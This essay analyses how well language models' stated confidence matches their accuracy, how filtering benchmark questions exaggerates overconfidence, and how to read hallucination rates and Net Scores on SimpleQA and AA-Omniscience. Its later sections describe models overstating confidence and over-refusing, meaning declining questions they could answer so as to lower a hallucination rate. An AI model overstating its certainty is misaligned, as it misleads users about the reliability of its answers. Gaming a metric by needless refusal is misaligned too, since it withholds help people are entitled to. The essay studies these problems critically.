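Small changes in how testers ask for confidence can alter the measured calibration as much as changing the model. ChatGPT's calibration error on TriviaQA was 0.068 when Tian and colleagues asked for an answer and a probability together, and 0.131 when they asked for the probability in a second message. On a set of science questions, asking for four possible answers with a probability for each, instead of only one, reduced the error from 0.234 to 0.065. The team tried this because considering alternatives also reduces overconfidence in people.

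Yang and colleagues tested 17 prompts on 11 models and 10 sets of questions. They wanted to know why Tian's team had found stated confidence to be well calibrated while another group had found the opposite. When they tried both groups' prompts on the same models, the prompt from Tian's team gave better calibration, especially for larger models. This suggests that the two groups' results differed at least partly because their prompts were worded differently.

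The best prompt also varied with model size. For larger models, it combined a request for the probability of being correct, a longer explanation and five examples, which reduced the average gap to 7 points. A simple request for a probability worked best for smaller models, because elaborate prompts made their confidence less reliable.

Adding examples to the prompt doesn't reliably help, either. In *On Calibration of Large Language Models* (2026), three examples improved the Brier scores of three small models on school mathematics but slightly worsened them on TriviaQA.

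A calibration score therefore depends on the prompt as well as the model. Using one prompt for every model makes a comparison consistent, but it may still favour models that respond well to that wording. Repeating the test with two or three reasonable prompts shows whether the ranking stays the same, and it requires far fewer responses than asking every question 100 times.

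## How well stated confidence tracks accuracy

In 2024, Wei and colleagues at OpenAI asked four of the company's models to state their confidence in their SimpleQA answers as a percentage. Accuracy rose with stated confidence but stayed well below it, so the models consistently overstated their confidence. Larger models were better calibrated, with o1-preview ahead of o1-mini and GPT-4o ahead of GPT-4o-mini.

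When each question was asked 100 times, accuracy also rose with how often a model gave the same answer. For o1-preview, answer frequency and accuracy were roughly equal, although its stated numerical confidence on the same questions was too high. Exact text matching may make frequency and accuracy look slightly closer than they are.

A larger model can look better calibrated just because it answers more questions correctly. GPT-4o got 38% of the questions right and GPT-4o-mini got 9%. If both had stated 80% confidence in every answer, GPT-4o's confidence would have been too high by 42 points and GPT-4o-mini's by 71, even though neither model's confidence would have distinguished right answers from wrong ones. *Selectively Answering Ambiguous Questions* (2023), which measured confidence without asking for a percentage, found that smaller models were much less accurate on closed-book questions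 but about equally well calibrated.

### Why earlier studies looked more encouraging

Earlier work had suggested that models' confidence matched their accuracy fairly well. *Language models (mostly) know what they know* (Kadavath and colleagues, 2022) found that calibration improved as models were trained with more computation. Lin, Hilton and Evans showed in the same year that a model can learn to express calibrated uncertainty in words. In 2023, Tian and colleagues measured a low calibration error for GPT-4 on TriviaQA.

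These results conflict with SimpleQA's less than they seem to. *An Analysis of Training-Free Self-Reported Confidence in Language Models* (2026) compares the three. Kadavath's team used the probability that a model assigns to its own answer being true, and Lin's team trained a model to express its uncertainty. Only Tian's team used the same method as Wei and colleagues, asking ready-made chat models to state their confidence as a number.

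The questions account for most of the remaining difference. GPT-4 got about 90% of TriviaQA right, so a model that stated 90% confidence in every answer would be almost perfectly calibrated there if it were equally accurate. If it did the same on SimpleQA with GPT-4o's accuracy of about 38%, it would be overconfident by 52 points. Good calibration on an easy test may show only that a model's usual confidence happens to match its accuracy on that test.

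### Measurements since 2024

Humanity's Last Exam has the longest record of stated confidence. About two-fifths of its questions are in mathematics, so it tests reasoning as well as recall. The figures below come from the exam's *Nature* article, *A benchmark of expert-level academic questions to assess AI capabilities* (2026), and from *How Calibrated Are OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini?* (Han, Lee and colleagues, 2025). Those for the last three models come from results that Phan and colleagues' partners at Scale AI listed in May 2026. Calibration error is RMS error in percentage points. The last column shows roughly what the error would be if the model always stated 100% confidence.

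| Model | Accuracy | Calibration error | Error if always 100% sure |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 2.7% | 89 | 97 |
| o1 | 8.0% | 83 | 92 |
| o3 | 20.3% | 34 | 80 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 21.6% | 72 | 78 |
| GPT-5 | 25.3% | 50 | 75 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 36.2% | 47 | 64 |
| GPT-5.4 Pro | 44.3% | 38 | 56 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 46.4% | 51 | 54 |

When the exam launched in early 2025, models such as GPT-4o and o1 were nearly as badly calibrated as they could be. Calibration errors have fallen since, partly because a model that is right more often can't be overconfident by as much. Gemini 3.1 Pro's error is 51, compared with GPT-4o's 89, but that is only about 3 points lower than it would be if the model claimed complete certainty on every answer. For GPT-5.4 Pro and Claude Opus 4.7, the difference is 17 or 18 points.

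o3 had the lowest error in the table, 34, but its stated confidence did not do significantly better than random numbers. When Han and colleagues replaced its percentages with random numbers between 0 and 100, the error was 36. o3 spread its percentages almost evenly over the scale, with an average of 55%, while o1 averaged 93%. Lower confidence reduces the error on a test where most answers are wrong, even if it is no higher for right answers than for wrong ones.

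In December 2026, the most accurate model on the live leaderboard for Phan and colleagues' exam answered 54.8% of the questions correctly and had a calibration error of 39. If it had always claimed to be certain, its error would have been about 45. The second most accurate model answered 46.5% correctly and had an error of 20, the lowest on the leaderboard. ffrench-Constant and colleagues tested 15 models on 200 private multiple-choice questions and also found that the most accurate model was not the best calibrated. Newer models were not always better than older ones.

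No comparable figure appears to have been published for the best current models on short factual questions. Claude Fable 5.2 has the highest accuracy on AA-Omniscience, but nobody seems to have published how well its stated confidence matches its accuracy on that test or on either version of SimpleQA.

The nearest recent results are for smaller models. On *KoSimpleQA*, the Korean counterpart of SimpleQA, Meta's Llama 3.1-70B had an expected calibration error of 71.4 points. Two much smaller models specialised in Korean, HCX SEED-14B and Kanana 1.5-8B, had errors of 61.5 and 64.1. Models with higher F-scores tended to be better calibrated, so the Korean models' lower errors probably come from answering more questions correctly. Models often stated confidence close to 100% even for wrong answers.

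On other kinds of tasks, the gap between stated confidence and accuracy varies in size and even in direction. The table adds results from *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong* (2026), which gave models documents to answer from, and *Do Large Language Models Know What They Don't Know?* (2025), which used questions from a prediction market.

| Task | Model | Average stated confidence | Accuracy |
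|---|---|---|---|
| Humanity's Last Exam | o3 | 55% | 20% |
| Simple school mathematics | o3 | 84% | 97% |
| Humanity's Last Exam | o1 | 93% | 8% |
| Simple school mathematics | o1 | 100% | 96% |
| Questions on supplied documents | GPT-5.6-sol, answers at 90% or more | 98.5% | 83% |
| Prediction-market questions | Five models, range | 74–82% | 65–69% |

o3 was overconfident on the hard questions and underconfident on the easy ones. Its accuracy differed by 76 points between the two tests, but its average confidence differed by only 29. Psychologists know the same pattern in people as the hard–easy effect.

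GPT-5.6-sol put nearly all of its answers in the top confidence band, so users could not have told from its percentages which 17% were wrong. *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong* also reports that 72% of the wrong answers from six companies' models came with a stated confidence of at least 80%. That figure does not by itself show overconfidence, because even a perfectly calibrated model that states 90% for most of its answers will make most of its mistakes at 90%. The gap between GPT-5.6-sol's stated confidence of 98.5% and its accuracy of 83% is better evidence.

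Some recent results are much better. In *Self-Anchoring Calibration Drift in Large Language Models* (2026), Claude Sonnet 4.6's confidence on factual questions was close to its accuracy. On technical questions, however, by the fifth turn of a conversation it stated about 95% confidence and was right about 80% of the time. In *Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs With Proofs Under Minimal Formalism* (2026), GPT-5.2, Gemini 3.1 and Claude Opus 4.5 had average calibration errors of 12 or 13 points. Neither result shows how well calibrated these models would be on SimpleQA, because calibration depends heavily on how hard the questions are.

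### How a filter can make a model look overconfident

The largest gaps between stated confidence and accuracy come from tests whose makers chose questions that models had got wrong. Choosing questions this way always lowers accuracy, but whether it also creates overconfidence depends on why the models failed.

Suppose a perfectly calibrated model states 80% confidence on each of 1,000 questions and gets 800 right. A filter keeps only the questions it got wrong, and the model answers those again, still stating 80%. Three versions of this model have the same results on the full set but very different results on the filtered one.

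| Chance of being right on each of the 1,000 questions | Questions kept | Accuracy on a fresh try |
|---|---|---|
| 100% on 800 questions, 0% on 200 | 200 | 0% |
| 100% on 500 questions, 60% on 500 | about 200 | 60% |
| 80% on every question | about 200 | 80% |

In the first case, the model always fails on the same 200 questions, so on the filtered set it seems wholly overconfident. In the last case, every failure was bad luck, and the model is as well calibrated after filtering as before. In general, if the model's average chance of being right is *m*, and that chance has a variance of *v* from question to question, then accuracy on the kept questions is

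*m* − *v* ÷ (1 − *m*).

In the middle row, *m* is 0.8 and *v* is 0.04, which gives 0.8 − 0.04 ÷ 0.2 = 0.6.

The filter therefore damages calibration when some questions are harder for the model than others and its stated confidence doesn't reflect this. In the invented pool used earlier to illustrate SimpleQA's filter, a model had a 95% chance of being right on each of 7,000 well-known facts and a 20% chance on each of 3,000 little-known ones. If it states those chances as its confidence, the filter lowers both its accuracy and its average confidence to 42.7%, so it stays calibrated. If it can't tell the two kinds of fact apart and states 72.5% throughout, it is calibrated on the whole pool but 30 points overconfident on the filtered set.

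SimpleQA kept a question only if at least one model got it wrong, and declining to answer did not count as a mistake. The trainers therefore discarded questions that every model declined to answer. Keeping those questions would have made the models look better calibrated.

Real models are probably closer to the first row of the table than to the last, at least on very hard questions. Humanity's Last Exam rejected questions that leading models could answer, and leading models then got less than 10% of the finished exam right. If o1's chance of answering each question correctly had been 93%, as its average confidence implied, it would have got most of them right on a fresh try. But o1 might have looked less overconfident on all the questions that contributors submitted. Only about 13,000 of more than 70,000 attempts to stump the models succeeded, so in most cases at least one model did well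 enough for the question to be rejected.

### The same dispute about people

Psychologists had this argument about people in the 1990s. Many experiments had found that people who say they are 80% sure of an answer to a general-knowledge question are right much less than 80% of the time. Gigerenzer, Hoffrage and Kleinbölting (1991) suspected that this was because researchers tend to pick questions with surprising answers. They asked people which of two randomly chosen German cities had more inhabitants, and average confidence was within about a percentage point of accuracy. On a conventional set of general-knowledge questions, the same people were overconfident by about 14 percentage points.

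Juslin (1994) tested the explanation by comparing questions that people had chosen for a quiz with questions drawn at random from the same subject. Respondents were overconfident on the chosen questions but largely not on the random ones.

Others replied that the selection of questions explained only part of the overconfidence. Griffin and Tversky (1992) drew pairs of American states at random and still found overconfidence, notably when people judged which state had the higher rate of school graduation. Erev, Wallsten and Budescu (1994) pointed to another statistical effect. If people's stated confidence contains random error, many of the highest figures will be too high by chance, so the answers given with those figures will be right less often than stated. Juslin, Winman and Olsson (2000) later reviewed 130 sets of results and found average overconfidence of about 9 points with selected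 questions and 1 point with representative ones. That supports Gigerenzer's position on average overconfidence, but it doesn't rule out real overconfidence on particular subjects.

A filter such as SimpleQA's should have a stronger effect than a psychologist's choice of quiz questions, because it removes questions for having been answered correctly. Such filtering also complicates comparisons between people and models. *GRACE* (2025) found that people were less accurate than models but generally better calibrated. However, its question writers had revised the questions until they were hard for models but still answerable by people, which could have made the models, but not the people, look overconfident.

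### How much of the gap selection explains

Three pieces of evidence suggest that selection exaggerates models' overconfidence but doesn't create all of it.

The first piece of evidence comes from SimpleQA itself. o1-preview's answer frequency roughly matched its accuracy, even though its stated confidence was too high on the same filtered questions. So the questions did not make every measure of confidence look poorly calibrated. This evidence is only suggestive, because the filter used GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 and may have affected o1-preview less.

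Models are also overconfident on questions that were not selected for having stumped them. On the prediction-market questions, which came from a public exchange, the five models' average confidence exceeded their accuracy, but by at most 17 points, far less than on Humanity's Last Exam.

ChatGPT also proved overconfident in one experiment in *Quantifying uncert-AI-nty*, which gave people and ChatGPT the same questions. People got an average of 15.5 questions right and afterwards estimated that they had got 16.7. ChatGPT got 16.3 right and estimated 22.9. The two were about equally accurate, but ChatGPT overestimated its score by more than five times as much. Because both answered the same questions, the difficulty of the questions does not easily explain that difference. However, both estimated a total score, which is a different task from giving a percentage confidence for each answer.

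The closest existing comparison of filtered and unfiltered questions is *Consistency and Uncertainty* (2024), which tested a model that answers questions about images. It found the model systematically overconfident on an adversarial set, but not on another set of unfamiliar questions. This fits the selection explanation, but the sets differed in more than how they were filtered, and the confidence scores came from the model's internal probabilities rather than its stated confidence.

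To find out whether models are overconfident on short factual questions or only appear so because the questions were filtered for difficulty, researchers would need a pool of finished, checked questions from before the filtering. They would ask a model for an answer and a percentage confidence on every question, then compare its calibration on the whole pool, on the questions the same model had got wrong on an earlier try, and on those an unrelated model had got wrong. If answers given at 80% confidence are right only 50% of the time across the whole pool, the model is overconfident. If they are right 80% of the time across the pool and 50% of the time only after filtering, the filtering caused the apparent overconfidence. Comparing the two filtered sets would show how much the effect depends on which model is used for filtering.

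Nobody seems to have published a comparison of calibration with and without the filter that removes easy questions, although it would take little effort. The Chinese SimpleQA team, for example, discarded about 3,690 questions because five models had all answered them correctly. Running the confidence prompt on those questions as well as the final 3,000 would come close to this comparison. SimpleQA's public questions aren't enough, since Wei and colleagues did not release the ones that the filter rejected.

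### Why models overstate their confidence

Researchers have proposed several causes for the overconfidence that selection doesn't explain. One is preference training, in which developers adjust a model towards responses that people rate highly. This teaches the model to sound sure if raters prefer answers that do.

*Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* explains that training a base model on text tends to produce well-calibrated probabilities. Poor calibration therefore plausibly comes from later training. The best-known example is in OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023), where GPT-4's calibration error on multiple-choice questions rose from 0.007 before this later training to 0.074 after it. *Selectively Answering Ambiguous Questions* similarly found that training Google's PaLM to follow instructions made it much more accurate, but made its probabilities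 less well calibrated and worse at separating right answers from wrong ones.

Both results concern the probabilities that a model assigns to its words. They show that later training can make these probabilities less well calibrated, but not that it inflates the percentages a model states. Tian and colleagues found that, after such training, stated percentages were often better calibrated than the word probabilities.

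Another proposed cause is training that rewards only right answers. Kalai and colleagues argue that such training encourages guessing. It also does nothing to make the stated percentage accurate, since a right answer gets the same reward whether the model states 60% or 100% confidence. This can't be the whole explanation, because stated confidence differs so much among OpenAI's reasoning models. On Humanity's Last Exam, it averaged 96% for o3-mini and 55% for o3.

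A third explanation, argued in *Language Is an Insufficient Substrate for Quantitative Reasoning* (2026), is that models imitate how people talk when they are sure of something, but don't learn how often those people are right. People who write down an answer and a percentage are usually fairly sure of the answer, so a model imitating them would tend to state high figures. Models with 3 to 9 billion parameters do state close to the maximum in more than 90% of cases, whether or not they are right, according to *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* (2026). But imitation alone would not explain why accuracy rose with stated confidence on SimpleQA.

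Studies of models' internal workings suggest that models often contain information about whether an answer is right that their stated confidence doesn't reflect. *Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models* (2026) found a pattern in models' internal activity that gives a well-calibrated estimate of how likely the answer is to be right. A separate pattern governs the percentage the model states, and the two are almost unrelated, with a similarity below 0.04 (1 would mean identical). *What Single-Prompt Accuracy Misses* (2026) found the worst overconfidence where models' token probabilities were spread over many options, a sign of uncertainty, but stated confidence stayed high. In one of its tests, average stated confidence was 60 to 78 points above accuracy.

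These findings make it more likely that better training or processing can narrow the gap, because a method can read or report the model's internal estimate without teaching it anything new about what it knows. They don't show which stage of training causes the gap.

### Correcting the figures afterwards

The easiest remedy is to grade a sample of answers and rescale the model's percentages to match its actual accuracy. *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence* (2026), which asked coding agents how likely their software fixes were to work, compared rescaling with a prompt that told the model to look for faults. In one case, the prompt lowered the estimate for a faulty fix from 85% to 25%. For one model, though, it mostly lowered every estimate by a similar amount, and rescaling the estimates made without the prompt worked better, with a calibration error of 0.01. For other models,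 the prompt also helped to distinguish good fixes from bad ones, which rescaling cannot do.

*Claim-Level Confidence Calibration for Reliable Decision Making with Large Language Models* (2026) confirms that limit on TriviaQA. Rescaling substantially lowered calibration error but did not change the ranking of answers, so discarding doubtful ones brought no more benefit than before.

A correction also works only for questions like those used to fit it. One fitted on TriviaQA might leave a stated 90% unchanged, though on SimpleQA a stated 90% should perhaps be lowered to 40%. Even on suitable questions, later selection can undo the correction. In *StartLux-Decision* (2026), a system generated 16 answers to each question and kept the one with the highest confidence score. The researchers had calibrated the scores on individual answers, but the scores were too high for the selected answers in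 111 of 113 combinations of models. The highest of 16 scores is often high partly by chance, the same effect Erev's team described in people. Fitting the correction on selected answers instead reduces the problem without retraining the models.

Changing the prompt takes almost no effort, but its effect on calibration is hard to predict. When Han and colleagues asked o3 to explain its confidence on school mathematics, the model's calibration error fell from 24 to 9 points, even though it never gave an explanation. The same change did not affect the calibration of OpenAI's other models.

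Researchers with access to a model's internal activity can train a probe, a small program that uses that activity to predict whether the model will answer correctly. *On Calibration of Large Language Models* compared probes with stated confidence on TriviaQA. It scored both against how often the model gets each question right, using the Brier score, where lower is better.

| Model | Random figures | Stated confidence | Probe |
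|---|---|---|---|
| Olmo-3-7B-Instruct | 0.275 | 0.272 | 0.110 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.287 | 0.246 | 0.116 |
| gpt-oss-20b | 0.264 | 0.120 | 0.103 |

Olmo's stated confidence was barely better than random numbers, but its probe did about as well as those of the other two models. Using a probe helped much less for gpt-oss-20b, whose stated confidence was already informative. Training a probe requires graded questions and access to the model's internal activity, which users of most commercial models can't see. The method in *Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap* also needs this access, because it reads the model's internal estimate and then adjusts the model's activity so that the stated percentage matches it. Its calibration error was substantially lower than that of either ordinary stated confidence or an earlier correction method.

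### Training models to state better figures

Developers can instead include the percentage in the reward during training. A simple version gives 1 point for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, then subtracts the Brier penalty. A wrong answer at 90% confidence earns −0.81, while the same wrong answer at 10% earns −0.01. If an answer has a probability *q* of being right and the model states *c*, the average reward is

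*q*² − (*c* − *q*)².

The model gets the highest expected reward, *q*², by stating its true chance of being right, *q*. Because *q*² rises with *q*, the model still has reason to find the best answer and can't gain by deliberately giving a bad one with 0% confidence. *Beyond Binary Rewards* (Damani et al., 2025) tested this kind of reward and reported much better calibration with no loss of accuracy.

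SimpleQA is a hard test for such training because smaller models get most answers wrong, so a model can get a low calibration error just by giving nearly every answer the same low percentage. *CALIBER* (2026) trains a model to state its confidence both before and after reasoning. Among methods applied to a 7-billion-parameter model, it had the best combination on SimpleQA of calibration and discrimination, the ability to separate right answers from wrong ones. With a 30-billion-parameter model, another method had a lower calibration error, but CALIBER was substantially better at discrimination.

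If a model could be trained to state how often it would give the same answer when asked repeatedly, one response would provide the benefit of many. *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* tried this with Google's small Gemma 3 4B. The method failed under the study's preregistered plan and worked only after later changes, so the result needs repeating before anyone relies on it. Sampling many answers takes more computation but remains more dependable. It restored much of the calibration that PaLM had lost on ambiguous questions through instruction training.

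### Making answers less specific

All these methods change the stated confidence and keep the answer the same. In *Conformal Linguistic Calibration*, Jiang, Liu and Van Durme (2025) instead make the answer vaguer until it is reliable enough, much as a person who can't remember the exact year of an event might name the decade.

One method samples many answers to a question and groups those that mean the same thing. It builds a set of answers, starting with the most common one and adding those closest to it. If a model's most common answer for the year of Brexit is 2020, but it sometimes gives 2019 or 2016, the method adds 2019 first, even if 2016 is more common than 2019. A language model then writes a statement that covers the set, such as "Brexit happened in 2019 or 2020." The method uses graded examples to determine how large the set must be to reach a chosen level of reliability, and the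 guarantee holds only for questions similar to those examples.

With this approach, a model with 7 billion parameters was more accurate on SimpleQA than GPT-4o, although it did not know more facts. Jiang and colleagues counted true but less precise answers as correct, whereas SimpleQA's own grader usually treats them as not attempted. Any answer becomes true if it is vague enough, so an accuracy figure for this method means little without a measure of how much detail the answers lost.

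The method also requires many sampled answers and several more language model calls for each question. Jiang and colleagues reduced this computation by training a model to do the rewriting directly.

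## Whether models decline to answer when they do not know

A model can state its confidence accurately and still give answers it should have withheld. If it is 30% sure of a date, it may give the date anyway, and a user who hasn't asked for a percentage sees only the date. Tests of stated confidence check only how well a model judges its chance of being right, but declining well also requires it to withhold the answer when that chance is too low.

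A confidence test doesn't measure whether a model declines to answer when it is unsure, because the test requires a best guess on every question. Suppose a model has a 90% chance of being right on each of 40 questions and a 30% chance on each of 60 others, and its stated confidence matches those figures. Its calibration is perfect whether it would normally answer all 100 questions or only the 40 it is fairly sure of. On average, it would get 54 right and 46 wrong by answering everything, and 36 right and 4 wrong by answering only the 40.

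### Reading the hallucination rate

AA-Omniscience measures this behaviour with its hallucination rate, which Jackson and colleagues calculate as

hallucination rate = incorrect ÷ (incorrect + partially correct + not attempted).

The rate is the share of false answers among the questions the model failed to get right, so it leaves out correct answers. The invented model's rate is 100% if it answers every question and about 6% (4 ÷ 64) if it answers only the 40.

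The hallucination rate is the share of the questions a model didn't get right that it answered falsely, but people often read it as the share of all answers that are false. Voss (2026), in *Gemini 4 Carbon Hits 4.2% Hallucination Rate*, writes that Google's Gemini 4 Carbon hallucinates 4.2% of the time. Voss also places it among the models that answered at least 45% of the questions correctly. The 4.2% therefore applies to at most 55% of the questions, so the model answered at most 2.3% of all questions falsely. It may also have declined half the questions, so a 4.2% rate doesn't mean that it got the other 95.8% right.

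The Decoder's *Gemini 3 Pro tops new AI reliability benchmark* comes closer to the correct definition when it describes the rate as a share of "all incorrect attempts", but that wording leaves out abstentions, which aren't attempts. If the denominator excluded abstentions and partial answers, every model's rate would be 100%.

Companies also use "hallucination rate" for other measurements. According to Fortune's *OpenAI quietly boosts some of Astra's evaluation metrics amid rare delay* (2026), OpenAI's launch post for GPT-6 Astra first gave a hallucination rate of 4.2%, then 2% in a version from later the same day. On AA-Omniscience the model's rate was 51%. Figures so far apart can't be measuring the same thing, and readers can learn little from them without knowing the questions and the denominator.

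### Turning the rate back into wrong answers

The rate becomes easier to interpret next to accuracy. If *A* is a model's accuracy and *H* its hallucination rate, both as fractions, then the model failed to get 1 − *A* of the questions right and gave false answers to *H* × (1 − *A*) of them. Since the Net Score is accuracy minus the share of wrong answers,

Net Score = 100 × [*A* − *H* × (1 − *A*)].

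Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI's GPT-5.5 is the new leading AI model* (2026) reports an accuracy of 57% for GPT-5.5, the highest at the time, and a hallucination rate of 86%. The model therefore gave wrong answers to 86% of the 43% of questions it did not answer correctly, or about 37% of all questions. Subtracting 37 from 57 gives a Net Score of 20, which matches the figure Artificial Analysis published.

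Gemini 3.1 Pro answered 55% of the questions correctly and about 22% wrongly. When it did not give a correct answer, it gave a wrong one 50% of the time. Its published Net Score was 33. GPT-5.5 answered two more questions per hundred correctly than Gemini, but about 14 more wrongly.

The formula also gives Claude Opus 4.7's missing accuracy figure. With a rate of 36% and a Net Score of 26, it must have answered about 46% of the questions correctly and about 20% incorrectly. Claude's rate was the lowest of the three, but Gemini 3.1 Pro would be the better choice for most purposes, because it gave many more right answers and only slightly more wrong ones.

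Comparing rates alone can mislead even more. Claude 4.5 Haiku, a small model, had a rate of 26% at the benchmark's launch, about half that of Gemini 3.1 Pro. But Haiku's accuracy was only 16%, so it answered about 22% of all the questions incorrectly. Gemini gave about as many wrong answers and more than three times as many correct ones.

### How developers' models have changed

On SimpleQA in 2024, Anthropic's Claude 3 models declined often and OpenAI's GPT-4o almost never did. The grades published by Wei and colleagues show how often each model gave a wrong answer instead of declining, as a share of the questions it did not answer correctly. This rate was 98% for GPT-4o, 48% for Claude 3 Opus and 21% for Claude 3 Haiku. OpenAI's first reasoning models declined somewhat more often than GPT-4o, and the rate for o1-preview was 84%.

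In November 2025, the companies' models differed in a similar way on AA-Omniscience, whose prompt invites models to decline. In the table, the figures marked "about" and all the shares of wrong answers come from the formula or from limits implied by the published rankings.

| Date | Model | Accuracy | Hallucination rate | Wrong, of all questions | Net Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| November 2025 | Claude 4.5 Haiku | 16% | 26% | 22% | about −6 |
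| November 2025 | Claude 4.1 Opus | 36% | 48% | 31% | 5 |
| November 2025 | Grok 4 | 39% | 64% | 39% | about 0 |
| November 2025 | GPT-5 | 39% | 81% | 49% | about −10 |
| April 2026 | Gemini 3.1 Pro | 55% | 50% | 22% | 33 |
| April 2026 | Claude Opus 4.7 | about 46% | 36% | 20% | 26 |
| April 2026 | GPT-5.5 | 57% | 86% | 37% | 20 |
| September 2026 | Claude Fable 5 | 65% | 64% | 22% | about 43 |
| September 2026 | Claude Fable 5.1 | 67% | 73% | 24% | 43 |
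| December 2026, v1.1 | Claude Fable 5.2 | 79% | about 57% | 12% | 67 |
| December 2026, v1.1 | Gemini 4 Carbon | about 45–65% | 4% | 1–2% | about 43–64 |

**Google** has changed the most. Gemini 3 Pro had a rate of 88% at its launch, the same as Gemini 2.5 Pro. The Decoder's *Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview tops Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index* reports that the next version's rate was 38 points lower. On Artificial Analysis's early 2026 leaderboard, accuracy fell only from 56% to 55% between the two versions, while the Net Score rose from 16 to 33. Wrong answers therefore fell from about 40% of the questions to about 22%. If the two versions had learned the same facts, the newer one withheld about 18 wrong answers for each right one it lost, so it was very good at choosing which answers to withhold. If the newer version had learned more, it may have withheld more right answers than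 the scores suggest.

By December 2026, Gemini 4 Carbon at medium effort and Gemini 4 Argon at high effort had the two lowest rates on the Artificial Analysis leaderboard, both about 4%. Neither was among the top three for accuracy or Net Score. Gemini 4 Carbon's accuracy therefore can't have been much above 65%, since a higher figure would have put its Net Score in the top three.

**OpenAI**'s models kept guessing for longer. GPT-5.5 improved on GPT-5.4 by 14 points of Net Score, mostly because it knew more, and GPT-5.6 Sol reached a rate of 92%. Artificial Analysis' *GPT-6 Astra ties leadership with Claude Fable 5.1* (2026) puts GPT-6 Astra's rate at 51% at maximum effort, with accuracy four points higher than Sol's. Astra therefore gave roughly half as many wrong answers as Sol. Since accuracy rose too, Astra can't simply have declined more questions of every kind. Artificial Analysis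 reports that Astra's Net Score of 44 at high effort was the best on the original version of the benchmark, one point ahead of Claude Fable 5.1.

Anthropic's models moved the other way. Artificial Analysis (2026) reported in July that Claude Opus 5 was seven points more accurate than Opus 4.8, but its hallucination rate rose by 14 points to 50%. The higher rate doesn't make Opus 5 the worse model, because by the formula its Net Score still rose if Opus 4.8 had answered more than a quarter of the questions correctly. Opus 4.7 had already answered nearly half correctly.

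In tests that Artificial Analysis (2026) described in September, Fable 5.1 attempted 93.4% of the questions and Opus 5 attempted 87.8%. Fable 5.1 got 1.8 percentage points more of the questions right than Fable 5 did, but also 1.8 points more wrong, so the Net Score was unchanged. Fable 5 is therefore the better choice for someone who thinks a false answer does more harm than a right one does good.

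For Fable 5.2, an accuracy of 79% and a Net Score of 67 imply that it still gave false answers to about 57% of the questions it didn't get right, though rounding in the published figures allows anything from 51% to 63%. But there were so few of those questions that its share of wrong answers across the whole test was half that of Fable 5.1, which was tested on a version with different questions.

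It is therefore no longer true that Claude models tend to decline when unsure while rival models guess. Within a few months, a company can change how often its models decline to answer, so its reputation is a poor guide to how its next model will behave.

Small differences across these dates mean little. Artificial Analysis (2026) gave Fable 5 a Net Score of 40 in June, but the September figures imply 43 for the same model. Between those dates, Artificial Analysis (2026) changed its graders and reported slightly higher scores in general. Fable 5's results also include answers from Opus 4.8, because Anthropic's system sends that model the questions its safety filter flags. This happened in about 8% of the tasks in Artificial Analysis's wider set of tests, mostly on scientific questions, including some from AA-Omniscience.

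The move to version 1.1 probably affects hallucination rates less than it affects accuracy. Removing a question that a model answers correctly leaves its hallucination rate unchanged, because the rate excludes correct answers. The new and corrected questions could still raise or lower the rate.

### Larger models don't abstain better

Hallucination rates on AA-Omniscience don't reliably fall as models get larger. In the launch results from Jackson and colleagues, Meta's Llama 3.1 405B had a higher Net Score than larger versions of Kimi K2 because its hallucination rate of 51% was among the lowest. NVIDIA's Nemotron Nano 9B V2, which has 9 billion parameters, also outscored models of similar or greater size.

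Within one company's family of models, the largest usually has the highest hallucination rate. The rates for the first three families come from the published SimpleQA grades, and the rates for the other two come from the SimpleQA Verified results of Haas's team.

| Family | Smallest | Middle | Largest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3 (Haiku, Sonnet, Opus) | 21% | 20% | 48% |
| GPT-4o (mini, full) | 99% | – | 98% |
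| o1 (mini, preview) | 69% | – | 84% |
| Gemini 2.5 (Flash Lite, Flash, Pro) | 82% | 96% | 98% |
| GPT-5 (Nano, Mini, full) | 36% | 28% | 89% |

A larger model can have a higher rate of wrong answers among the questions it doesn't get right, even if it judges its own knowledge as well as a smaller one does. Suppose two perfectly calibrated models are each asked 100 questions and answer whenever they are more than 50% sure. The smaller model has a 90% chance of being right on 10 questions, 60% on another 10 and 5% on the remaining 80. It answers 20 questions and on average gets 15 right and 5 wrong, so its rate is 5 wrong answers out of the 85 questions it didn't get right, or 6%. The larger model has a 90% chance on 40 questions, 60% on another 40 and 5% on the remaining 20. It answers 80 and on average gets 60 right and 20 wrong, so its rate is 20 out of 40, or 50%.

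Both models follow the same rule equally well. The smaller model's rate is lower because it has little idea of the answer to most of the questions it gets stuck on, which makes them easy to decline. The larger model has fewer questions like that and more that it almost gets right. Those near-correct answers may also explain some of Fable 5.2's 57%.

Model size has a smaller effect than training. Gemini 3 Pro and Gemini 3.1 Pro differed by one point in accuracy but 38 points in hallucination rate, so a difference in knowledge is unlikely to explain the gap in hallucination rate.

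### When a low rate means too much caution

A model can lower its hallucination rate by declining questions it could have answered, which is called over-refusal. Scoring models by this rate does little to discourage over-refusal, as the hypothetical model at the start of this section shows.

| Questions the model answers | Right | Wrong | Declined | Hallucination rate | Net Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
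| All 100 | 54 | 46 | 0 | 100% | 8 |
| A random half | 27 | 23 | 50 | 32% | 4 |
| Only the 40 it is 90% sure of | 36 | 4 | 60 | 6% | 32 |
| Half of those 40 | 18 | 2 | 80 | 2% | 16 |
| None | 0 | 0 | 100 | 0% | 0 |

Declining at random takes no judgement, yet it cuts the rate from 100% to 32%. Going from 40 answers to 20 cuts it again, though the model loses 18 right answers and avoids 2 wrong ones. The Net Score falls in both cases, which is a good reason to look at it together with the rate.

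Some very small models also have low rates on the real leaderboard. Before version 1.1, MiniCPM5-1B had the lowest, at 1%. In December 2026, LFM3-1.7B was third at 8%, just behind the two Gemini 4 models. Models this small store few facts, so their low rates come mostly from declining to answer.

A low rate may also result from technical failures or safety refusals rather than caution, because the grader is instructed to count an empty response as "not attempted", the same as "I don't know". One early 2026 leaderboard listed the reasoning version of Claude 4.1 Opus at 0%, although the launch results had Claude 4.1 Opus at 48%. The 0% is more likely to be a data error than a sign that the model never gave a false answer.

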